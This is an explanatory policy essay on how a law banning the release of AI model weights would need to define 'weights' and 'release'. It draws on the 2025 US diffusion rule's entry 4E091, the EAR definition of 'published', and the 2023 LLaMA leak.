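# Defining "release" in a law that forbids releasing AI model weights

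## What would a rule against releasing model weights forbid?

A non-release mandate is a legal rule that forbids the developer of an AI model from publishing the model's weights, and perhaps from giving them to certain recipients. Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer.

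The case for a rule against releasing weights rests on that independence, because a holder can also strip out the model's safeguards. Much of the case against such a rule rests on it too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping the most capable systems closed, but it lists private local use, independent auditing, reproducible research and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of published weights.

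In the summer of 2026, US policymakers debated a ban on releasing model weights but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The US diffusion rule, an export control that the government issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May, described the weights it controlled in detail, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that it exempted published ones. Anyone drafting a ban still has to define "release", which covers more than it seems to.

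### What a weight file holds

A model of this kind is a program that performs a very long series of mathematical operations on its input. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the diffusion rule issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes how such a model is made. Engineers first design the arrangement of the operations (the architecture) and write it as code. At that point the outputs are close to meaningless. Training then feeds large quantities of data through the program while an algorithm measures the quality of the outputs and adjusts the weights, which determine how much the results of particular operations count. The Bureau also explains why a law would single out the weights. Architectures and supporting code are often public or easy enough to reconstruct, while producing new weights for an advanced model takes another training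 run on a large cluster of chips.

In safetensors, a common file format for weights, the first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is text that lists each block of numbers with its name, number type, shape and position in the file, according to the format's description on Docs.rs. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The file contains no executable code (PyTorch, *Safetensors*), so it does nothing by itself. To run the model, a user also needs code that carries out the architecture's operations, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a language model works on) and a machine with enough memory.

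The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. One trillion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each take up 2 terabytes. A file that size fits on an ordinary external drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up half a terabyte.

Sixteen bits per weight is not a fixed standard. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes; it would have been 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. The official files therefore average about four and a half bits per weight, so the "original" that everyone else copies is already a low-precision version.

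### Why nobody can recall a published copy

Digital copies are exact, and a person who has downloaded the weights needs nothing further from the developer. Deleting the original web page leaves the other copies in place. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* finds that a developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy.

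Copies of Kimi K3 spread at once. When Willison reported its publication on 27 July, he found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Another uploader has since posted *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, which compresses the weights further. The older Kimi K2 also exists as a plain duplicate on the hosting site Hugging Face. Liu's upload record, *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, lists weight files numbered out of 62, along with a licence and some configuration files.

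Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the law still has force after this point, because users have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these. A banned model would go underground, and ordinary companies would not use it there. This is persuasive about ordinary companies, but much less so about someone who has already saved the files and wants them for an attack, and the article concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities. A mandate is therefore most effective before publication, and if a gap in its wording lets a model through, an amendment will come too late for that model.

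### Publishing, transferring and giving access

People use "release" for three acts that leave the developer in very different positions.

Publishing weights means making them available to the public, as Moonshot did. Transferring weights means giving a copy to a named recipient, such as a customer or contractor. Giving access means letting someone use a model without holding its weights, usually through an API, an interface through which users send inputs to a hosted model and receive outputs. A developer that gives access can still shut the model off. A developer that transfers a copy can't shut that copy off, but it knows who holds the weights and probably has a contract with them. A developer that publishes weights can't shut the copies off either, and it has no contract with the people who hold them and doesn't know who they are.

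A single product launch can involve more than one of these acts. Moonshot opened Kimi K3's API eleven days before it published the weights (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*), so either date can correctly be called the model's release date.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. The weights of a closed-weight model stay with the developer and its chosen partners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks the options by how open they are. Access through an API, as with Anthropic's Claude 4, ranks low. Next comes an API that also lets customers train the model further for their own needs (OpenAI's GPT-5), then weights that anyone can download (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1), and finally models whose developers publish the training data and code too. Only the last group is fully open source. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open-weight models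 and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

The strongest models still have closed weights, but open-weight models are only slightly behind. On the capability index that Mozilla used in September 2026, closed-weight models took the top four places and open-weight models the next four. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Hugging Face, puts the lag at two to five months. A rule with a capability threshold just below the strongest models would cover models that anyone can already download.

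### How one set of weights becomes many

A drafter can't identify a model simply by pointing to a single file, because developers modify models and publish new versions. Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 of them from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网. Five techniques account for much of this variety.

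Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file and slightly alters the values. The practice is routine. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises developers to consider posting quantized versions for users with limited computing power, and the French company Mistral offers its Mistral Large 3 in 16-, 8- and 4-bit forms. Pruning also makes a model smaller, by removing some of its weights, layers or sub-networks.

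Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, often for a particular job. It can change what the model can do even if it changes the model's weights only slightly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three extra weeks of training raised Mistral Large 4's score on a programming test from 28% to 41% between its preview and its publication in October 2026.

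An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour and needs the base model to work. The teaching guide *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) recommends that beginners post the adapter alone, because it is small and keeps their work separate from the base weights. They can also merge the adapter and the base weights into one full-sized file.

Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs. The new model can be far smaller and need not contain any of the old model's weights. DeepSeek published six distilled models alongside R1, as Commey notes.

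### The thing and the act

A definition of release specifies which numbers count as the weights of a controlled model, meaning a model that the mandate covers, and what the developer may not do with those numbers. A drafter can make either part too narrow or too wide.

If the rule identifies controlled weights by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file, a developer could escape it by changing one weight in a trillion. The new file would have a different fingerprint, although nobody could tell the two models apart in use. Borrowing a definition from research on openness would be a less obvious mistake. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the provider supplies the complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. That strictness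 is right for scientists who need to reproduce a result, but in a prohibition it would create a loophole, because a developer could post every weight, hold back the tokenizer and fall outside the definition.

A definition can also easily be too broad. "Any numbers derived from a controlled model" would cover a toy model that a student trained on a few thousand of that model's answers, and perhaps a table of the controlled model's test scores.

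Defining the act of release raises the same problem. If the mandate forbids only posting weights for public download, the developer may sell a copy to each of ten thousand customers, any one of whom could post it. If it forbids moving or disclosing weights in any way, the developer may not copy them from one of its own data centres to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected that American developers might have to make similar transfers to store models at facilities abroad and serve foreign customers well.

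Moonshot AI's lawyers faced a similar drafting problem when they wrote the licence posted with Kimi K3, although a licence grants permission rather than forbidding release. The licence defines "the Software" as the weights, parameters, configuration files, code for running and training the model, and documentation. It separately defines "Model as a Service" as letting a third party use or fine-tune the model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. This second definition excludes products that build the model into a specific feature and services that only relay requests to models on someone else's servers. A company that offers Model as a Service and whose group revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months needs a further agreement before any commercial use. The licence lets others pass on copies far more freely.

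The distinction between files and access would work well in a law against releasing model weights. The list of files would be too broad, because a ban on releasing "the Software" would also stop a developer from publishing the documentation that outsiders need to judge whether the model is safe.

A rule's definition of the models it covers also has to fit its definition of the forbidden act. A rule that covers every derivative (a model made by altering another model's weights or training on its outputs) is fairly mild if it forbids only publication, because a business can still buy a customized copy. If the rule forbids every transfer, it bans those sales too.

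### Six requests from one developer

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has trained a model with one trillion weights, which it stores at 16 bits each in 2 terabytes of files. The model is clearly controlled, and the law reads, in full: "No developer may release the weights of a controlled model." Larkfield's lawyers receive six requests in a week.

1. The research team wants to post a 4-bit copy for anyone to download. The file is a quarter of the size, and rounding has changed almost every number in it. Are these still the model's weights?

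2. Another team wants to post an adapter that improves the model's legal drafting. It contains none of the original weights, and it is useless to anyone who lacks the base model, which at present means everyone outside Larkfield. Does that settle the matter, and would the answer change if a thief stole the base model next year?

3. A hospital wants to buy a version fine-tuned on medical text and run it on its own servers. Its reason is a common one: the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* gives healthcare as a field where data can be too sensitive to share with third parties. Here both halves of the definition are in doubt at once, because the weights are altered ones and the recipient is a single customer under contract.

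4. Larkfield is short of computing capacity and wants to run the model in a partner's cloud. The files would be the exact originals, on machines that another company owns and its staff maintain. Has Larkfield released anything if nobody at the partner ever opens them?

5. A government evaluator asks to borrow the weights for a month, to test what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. It promises to delete them afterwards. Does a public purpose, or a promise of deletion, make a transfer something other than a release?

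6. The sales team wants to open an API to the public. No weight would leave Larkfield's servers, though customers could save the answers and use them for distillation. Even the plain case, a question and a reply, is open to argument. After the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two hosted models, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asked whether a company that answers a foreigner's prompt has "exported" anything.

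The mandate's one sentence can allow all six requests or none of them, depending on how "weights" and "release" are defined. If "weights" means the exact files and "release" means publication, Larkfield can go ahead with everything, including the 4-bit copy that would permanently give the public a working version of its model. If "weights" includes anything made from the model or with its help, and "release" means letting anyone else hold or use it, Larkfield cannot even sell the model's answers to questions.

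## How did the 2025 US diffusion rule define the weights it controlled?

Larkfield's law defines neither "weights" nor "release". The diffusion rule of January 2025 defined weights at length in entry 4E091 of the US export control list, and that definition is a good starting point for drafting a non-release mandate. But the rule is export law, which governs what crosses borders and mostly doesn't restrict published information. A drafter can keep much of the rule's definition of weights but has to reverse its treatment of publication, because the mandate has to forbid publishing them.

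### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exporting goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs them and keeps a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). A company may need a licence to export a listed item. The diffusion rule classed model weights as a kind of know-how by listing them under ECCN 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, a category separate from software.

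The regulations apply to several acts. Exporting means sending an item out of the United States, including by uploading it to a foreign server. Reexporting means sending it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, as when one Brazilian company passes the files to another. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code inside the United States to a foreign person, roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. For example, if an engineer in California gives a copy of controlled weights to a visiting researcher from abroad, that counts as exporting them.

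None of these acts covers an American company handing weights to another American company within the United States. Under the diffusion rule, Larkfield could have sold copies to every American-owned hospital in Ohio without a licence. The Bureau saw part of the risk and added a warning for cloud companies that train a controlled model for a customer whose parent company is based outside a list of favoured countries. Although handing over the weights stayed lawful, the cloud company should ask whether the customer means to export them and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to.

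### "Any value learned during training"

The entry's heading covers "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'." A technical note below it defines parameters as any values learned during training, such as weights and biases. (A bias is a learned number that the model adds rather than multiplies by.) The note gives "model weights" as another name for parameters.

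The rule's definition is good for most purposes. It covers the weights whatever their file format or file name, and a company could not escape it by withholding the tokenizer. It excludes code, architecture and documentation, so developers can go on sharing them. However, read literally, it covers even one learned number out of a trillion in a controlled model. Nobody would bring that case, but the text does not say how many numbers would be enough.

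In the preamble, the long explanation printed before the binding text, the Bureau quoted an earlier executive order that defined weights differently, as numerical parameters that help determine a model's outputs. This definition depends on a number's function, while the one in 4E091 depends on its origin. The two definitions cover the same numbers in an unaltered file, but they can differ once somebody alters the file after training. For example, a rounded weight still helps determine the outputs, although training never produced that exact value.

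### Counting to 10^26

Under the second half of the heading, whether a model's parameters count depends on the amount of arithmetic in its training. The Bureau used this amount as a stand-in for capability because, it argued, more training operations go with better performance for a given architecture, and developers fix a budget of operations before training starts. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world and foreign sources also offered such models, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts expected the generation of models trained at 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities much easier. The Bureau acknowledged that better measures of capability might emerge and promised to consider them.

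A second technical note explains how to count, using a single layer of a network with I inputs and O outputs. Such a layer has N = I × O weights. To process one training example, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per weight, or 2N. It then works backwards through the layer to find out how each weight should change, and this costs another 4N. One example therefore takes 6N operations, and D examples take

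operations = 6 × N × D.

For a language model, D is roughly the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the entry covers the model. A model of this size reaches the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens.

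The files from those two training runs would have the same size and layout. An inspector with both files would need the developer's training records to tell which one the law covered, because the threshold depends on how a model was trained, and the file does not record that.

File size is also a poor guide because many large models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Larkfield's model has a trillion weights. If every token used all of them, training would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, but if each token used only 50 billion weights, it would take more than 330 trillion tokens. The note's worked example is a layer in which every weight takes part, but its general instruction is to count the operations for all relevant layers. A developer of a mixture of experts would therefore presumably count only the operations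 that were performed.

The count of training operations includes fine-tuning but not collecting and sorting the data. A developer can freely export a model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 operations, but if it spends another 3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning, the new version needs a licence. Any threshold of this kind treats some nearly identical models differently, and a company could avoid the rule by stopping training a little early.

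### Adding the operations of other models

A developer could also keep the count down by distilling a small model from a large one. Under the third technical note, if more than ten percent of a model's training operations involve unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer must add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights are unpublished, the developer must also add the operations used to train it.

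Take the 500-billion-weight model above, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and suppose that its developer keeps the weights private. A smaller model with 100 billion weights learns from 10 trillion tokens, which costs 6 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. If the large model wrote 15% of those tokens, generating them took roughly another 1.5 × 10^24, since producing text needs only the forward 2N per token. The result depends heavily on the details:

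| How the small model was trained | Operations counted | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the data from the closed large model, data kept private | 1.275 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, but the large model's weights are published | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| The same as the first case, but the developer publishes the generated data | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| 9% of the data from the closed large model | 6 × 10^24 | No |

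Under the note, different versions of one model count as a single generator, so a developer cannot split the work among ten snapshots to keep each below ten percent. If several closed models supplied the data, the developer adds the training operations of only the largest. The developer never has to count the same operation twice, even if one early model helped train two later ones that both helped train a third.

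The rule's weak point is that a developer that buys answers from a rival's API seldom knows how many operations the rival used in training. Without that number, which only the rival could provide, the developer cannot work out whether its own model is over the threshold.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. On a plain count, the entry would have missed several of the strongest models in the world. Under the note, the rule's count could be higher. If a model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and more than a tenth of them were on text from an older closed model that took 5 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, plus the operations used to generate the text. Outsiders can't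 calculate this total for Claude models without knowing where the training data came from.

Even so, the figures are a reason not to use 10^26 operations as the only test in a new law. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and the Bureau had observed in 2025 that closed developers' private methods gave them more capability for the same computation. As methods improve, a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of frontier models.

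### Who needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export weights that met the definition to any destination. It said the rule was this strict because a single diverted copy could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do.

The requirement was much lighter for some recipients. The rule listed nineteen favoured destinations: the United States itself, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and eleven countries of western and northern Europe. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was anywhere else faced a presumption of denial, meaning the Bureau would refuse the licence unless the applicant gave it a good reason not to. Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Singapore were not on the list.

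License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let exporters send controlled weights to companies from the favoured countries without a licence, provided that the weights went into a facility meeting the rule's security conditions. The exception excluded recipients in Macau and in Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Elsewhere, eligibility depended on who owned the recipient, so a German company's data centre in Brazil could hold the weights under the exception, but a Brazilian company's data centre in Germany could not. AIA was the only licence exception available for weights, whereas exporters of advanced chips had several.

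The rule exempted some deemed exports from licensing. Companies headquartered in a favoured country, a group that included every American developer, did not need a licence to share weights with foreign nationals who were their permanent regular employees. Without this exemption, the rule would have stopped much of the industry's daily work, since a laboratory would have needed permission to let an Indian engineer on its training team open the files. The exemption did not cover short-term contractors or visitors.

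The rule also covered weights made abroad. A model trained in Paris became subject to the EAR if the computers used to train it contained advanced chips or servers subject to US export controls, wherever those were made. The Bureau argued that nobody could train a model on 10^26 operations without such equipment. A note clarified that the foreign weights stayed covered after further training or modification, such as fine-tuning or quantization. According to the preamble, this was true even if the developer did that later work on uncontrolled chips. A non-release mandate may need a similar reach, since a developer that can't publish at home might otherwise train and publish through a foreign subsidiary.

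### Publication was the way out

The rule's first exclusion exempted the parameters of any model that had been "published," as the EAR define that term. According to the preamble, the control applied only to closed-weight models.

If Larkfield had wanted to send its weights to one Swiss-owned hospital in Zurich, it would have needed a licence and would have expected a refusal. It would not have needed a licence to post the same files on a public website, where anyone, including the hospital, could download them.

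The Bureau exempted published weights deliberately. It knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in publishing weights. Small research groups used them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, small companies had built some of the best translation tools on them, and governments could examine them for risks. The Bureau concluded that "for now" the benefits outweighed the dangers, and promised to keep watching. It also observed that developers held their most advanced weights closely, so the exemption seemed to weaken the controls very little. That reasoning relied on developers' commercial interest in keeping weights private, whereas a non-release mandate is meant for developers who decide to publish anyway.

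The same policy appears in the guidelines for approved data centres, whose operators could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The guidelines set conditions on guards, staff and networks, and on how fast an interface may let information out. They end with an exemption under which nothing in them is to "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The guidelines therefore left an operator free to publish weights, although it could not store controlled weights in an unapproved building.

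The entry also excluded unpublished models derived from published ones, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. This let users adapt open-weight models without having to think about export law.

The other route to exemption was a parity exclusion for closed models that the best published model had already matched. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. The preamble describes the exempt models as those less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The binding text uses a slightly different test, exempting any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

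Because the test compares operations rather than capabilities, it can give odd results. Suppose the figure is 3 × 10^26 operations. If a closed developer with excellent private methods uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that beats every published model, that model is excluded from control. If another developer uses 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model that is worse than the published one, that model remains controlled. Under the text, the figure also should not fall when algorithms improve, so that exporters can rely on it. As methods improve, the exclusion therefore covers increasingly capable closed models.

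For help with the calculation, exporters could rely on any guidance from the Bureau or any technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask the Bureau to classify the model. The exclusion applied wherever the best published model came from, so a Chinese company could end the control on an American company's closed model by publishing its own model's weights. Open-weight models are now only a few months behind the leading models, so the rule would control few closed models.

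To turn this rule into a non-release mandate, a drafter would have to delete the first exclusion and also forbid publication itself, whether or not anyone abroad downloads the files, because a list of exports and reexports does not clearly cover posting weights at home. The drafter would also have to review each of the other references to publication. The allowance for derivatives of published models still makes sense where the original was lawfully published. But the clause that stops counting another model's operations once the generated data is public no longer makes sense, because it would let a developer publish a distilled model by publishing its training text first.

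The parity exclusion is the hardest to carry over to a law that forbids release. There is a real argument for keeping it, since banning the publication of a model weaker than one already on the internet does little to protect anyone. But one unlawful upload or foreign publication would raise the threshold for everyone, and developers could then lawfully publish any model trained with fewer operations than the new threshold. A drafter who keeps the exclusion has to decide whether leaked and illegally published models count towards it.

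### Slips and ambiguities

The rule contains a surprising number of mistakes for a text that companies were supposed to obey within four months. Many are mismatches between the preamble and the binding text. The binding text takes precedence, but the mismatches still matter because compliance officers read the preamble to find out what the binding text means.

The rule's preamble sets the allowance for derivatives at 2 × 10^25 extra operations, but its text sets it at 2.5 × 10^25. If a company adds 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 8 × 10^25, the total is just over 10^26, and the new model exceeds the allowance in the preamble but not the one in the text.

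The preamble also gives two accounts of the licensing policy. On one page the Bureau applies a presumption of denial to "every license application" for these weights, and on the next it presumes approval for the favoured destinations. In the second account the presumption depends on the destination, while the binding text bases it on where the recipient is headquartered. An application to send the weights to a Brazilian company's data centre in Germany would get a presumption of approval under the second account and a presumption of denial under the binding text.

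Some of the rule's errors are only clerical. The preamble cites the wrong paragraph for the denial policy. The provision on foreign-made weights cites the review policy for chips, which gives countries allowances of processing power that make no sense for weights. The entry describes the capability benchmark as an "aggregate" of tests, while the section on classification requests describes it as an "average". An average is one kind of aggregate, but other kinds could rank the models differently.

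The binding text has a more serious fault. It sets the allowance for derivatives at 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes with that number. One is the technical note that defines how to count training operations. The other is the parity exclusion, which defines the number of operations needed to match the best published model. Suppose a company builds on a published model that was trained inefficiently, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and the parity figure is 1.2 × 10^26. The company may add up to 5 × 10^25 operations without a licence if the 25 percent refers to the original model's training, but only 3 × 10^25 if it refers to the parity figure. If it adds 4 × 10^25, it needs a licence only under the second reading.

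The first reading is probably right. The Bureau of Industry and Security's data-centre guidelines allowed operators to fine-tune a controlled model by up to 25 percent of "the training operations of the original AI model", which suggests that the Bureau meant the same base here. But a company that risks penalties for guessing wrong should not have to infer this from another part of the rule.

The text also leaves unclear whether it covers adapters or quantized copies of American models. It mentions quantization only in the note on foreign-made weights. A developer's lawyer could argue that the Bureau knew how to mention compressed copies and chose not to for American models. The Bureau could reply that the note only spelled out what was true of all weights. The entry doesn't settle which reading is right. It doesn't mention adapters at all. An adapter's numbers are values learned during training,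 but the drafters seem not to have considered whether they belong to "a model trained utilizing 10^26 or more operations" when training the adapter took a tiny fraction of that.

### Twenty-two months on the books

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau objected to the whole scheme, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation, in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

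GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office that works for Congress, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect a year after May 2025, when people commonly say it was rescinded. Commerce had announced the rescission in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation, and it told the GAO that it had begun rescinding the rule but had not finished. The GAO also held that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

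Commerce had made one attempt in the meantime. The Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The official agenda had described the final rule as rescinding only "portions" of the diffusion rule.

After the GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies dealing in covered weights to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, even though the agency in charge had promised not to apply it. The time limit for bringing export cases is five years, so a later administration might have brought cases over transactions made while the agency was not applying the rule.

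The diffusion rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips in foreign data centres. According to its summary, the new rule "formally rescinds the regulations implementing" the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster confirm that it took effect on the day of publication. The summary does not mention 4E091 by number, but it describes no exceptions to the rescission. The new rule also amends the control list in the EAR, which included 4E091, and the parts that contained the definition of model weights and the provision on foreign-made weights.

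The Bureau added that it had never enforced the diffusion rule. So no company had to defend its count of operations, and no enforcement case tested which "Note 2" the drafters meant or whether a compressed copy of an American model was covered. A legislature that borrows the wording of 4E091 will have no past enforcement to show how it works in practice.

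## What counts as publishing weights?

The diffusion rule did not control published weights, so its scope depended on how the EAR define "published". It would be a mistake to copy that definition into a non-release mandate, which makes publication the offence. The EAR definition exempts people from controls, and the same words have odd effects in a prohibition.

### Four ways to offer a download

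Under section 734.7(a) of the EAR, technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions that anyone may buy, libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at a conference, and posting on a public website. Manuscripts and datasets that an author sends to journal reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, also count if the author intends them to become public once accepted.

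The test therefore concerns who can get the material and what they may do with it afterwards. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with a trillion-weight model, could offer its weights in several ways.

A free download from an open website, with no conditions, is publication on any reading.

Anyone can get files under a click-through licence by ticking a box, so whether the weights count as published depends on the licence's terms. Kimi K3's licence restricts commercial use more than copying, and weights on such terms probably count as published. A licence that forbids passing on copies is a harder case because, read literally, it restricts further dissemination, which would mean the weights are not published. But copyright law also stops a magazine's subscribers from reprinting it, and magazines plainly count as published under the section. An ordinary ban on copying therefore can't be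 enough to make weights unpublished, though a real confidentiality agreement surely is. Ticking a box that says "I will not share these weights" falls somewhere between the two.

Weights can count as published even if they are sold, since the section covers anything that people are free to "obtain or purchase". The definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced in 2016 required publications to be free or to cost no more than copying and distributing them, but the current one has no price cap. Larkfield could charge ten million dollars a copy and still have published its weights, as long as anyone with the money could buy them and pass them on.

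The last case is access for any researcher who applies. Larkfield has not made the weights available to the public if it reads the applications and turns some down, but it has if a web form approves everybody. Hugging Face lets developers either grant access automatically once a user shares contact details or decide on each request themselves.

| How Larkfield offers the weights | Published under the EAR? | Can Larkfield refuse a stranger? |
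|---|---|---|
| Free download | Yes | No |
| Click-through licence that allows sharing | Probably | No |
| Click-through licence that forbids sharing | Doubtful | No |
| Paid download, open to any buyer, resale allowed | Yes | No |
| Application form with automatic approval, sharing allowed | Probably | No |
| Application form with a real decision | No | Yes |

It is unclear whether weights count as published if their licence forbids sharing. This does little harm in export law, because unpublished weights stay under control and the exporter has to apply for an export licence. In a non-release mandate, the same doubt helps the developer. Larkfield could let anyone online download its weights after ticking a box that promises not to share them, and argue that it had not published them.

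A mandate should therefore drop the condition about further dissemination and use a simpler test, whether a stranger can get a copy. This test gives a clear answer in every row of the table. It is harder to apply to a developer that rejects some applicants but approves ten thousand others. Each approval is a transfer to a named recipient, but the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved applicants, suggests that weights sent to ten thousand recipients would not stay private for long.

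### How LLaMA got out

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models ranging from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code for running them but limited access to the weights to non-commercial research. Academics, civil society groups, government bodies and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case.

On 3 March somebody posted the files as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Another user then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's code page on GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Meta defended its approval process and later sent takedown notices against some copies. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had posted llama.cpp, a program that converted the files to a different format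 and ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop.

Meta had transferred the weights to a limited number of recipients under a licence that forbade redistribution. Seven days after the announcement, the weights were in practice public. It is unclear whether they were also "published" under the Export Administration Regulations, because the definition does not specify who must do the publishing. Counting a thief's upload as publication would allow theft to free a model from export control, while excluding it would leave even a widely downloaded model controlled.

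That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the leak had happened and what Meta had done to assess the risk beforehand. At the time, no US law treated the leak as an offence by Meta.

### Is a leak a release by the developer?

Larkfield's one-sentence law gives no hint of whether fault matters. A legislature could settle the point in at least three ways.

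The law could require intent by forbidding developers to *knowingly* make weights available to the public. Meta would not have violated this version, since it chose its recipients and told them not to share. Neither would a developer whose engineer accidentally made a private folder public. But a developer that wanted its weights to leak could give copies to a few thousand loosely vetted "partners" and wait. Courts sometimes treat a practically certain result as one the defendant knew about, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the leak was that predictable.

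A negligence rule would instead require reasonable care to keep the weights from the public. Meta's case would then be arguable, and the argument would usefully focus on how many people received copies, how carefully Meta checked them, and whether it could have tested the model on its own servers first. But a court would decide this only after the weights were out, so the rule needs security standards that an inspector can check in advance.

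Under strict liability, the developer pays a fine whenever its weights become public, whatever the cause. This rule is the easiest to enforce and gives developers the strongest reason to limit the number of copies they hand out. But Larkfield would owe the same fine whether it uploaded the weights itself or a foreign intelligence service stole them through an unknown software flaw. A developer that discovered a theft would also have a reason to keep quiet in the hours when a warning would help most. Strict liability is easier to defend where no outsider was involved, as with the engineer and the folder.

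The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte's office drafted in July, uses "deploy" only for making a model available. It classifies unauthorized access to the weights, or their "exfiltration" (theft by copying them out), as a "critical safety incident". Large developers would have to publish a framework that includes how they protect non-public weights from unauthorized transfer and how they respond to incidents. A non-release mandate could likewise ban deliberate release and impose a separate, inspectable duty to keep the weights secure.

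A ban that applies only to developers would not cover the person who posted the LLaMA torrent. A rule that "no person may publish the weights of a controlled model" would cover that person, but it might also cover thousands of people who only wanted a copy, since torrent software normally uploads pieces of a file while downloading the rest. For people other than the developer, it seems unavoidable that the ban would apply only to those who publish weights knowingly.

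### "Deploy" and "make available"

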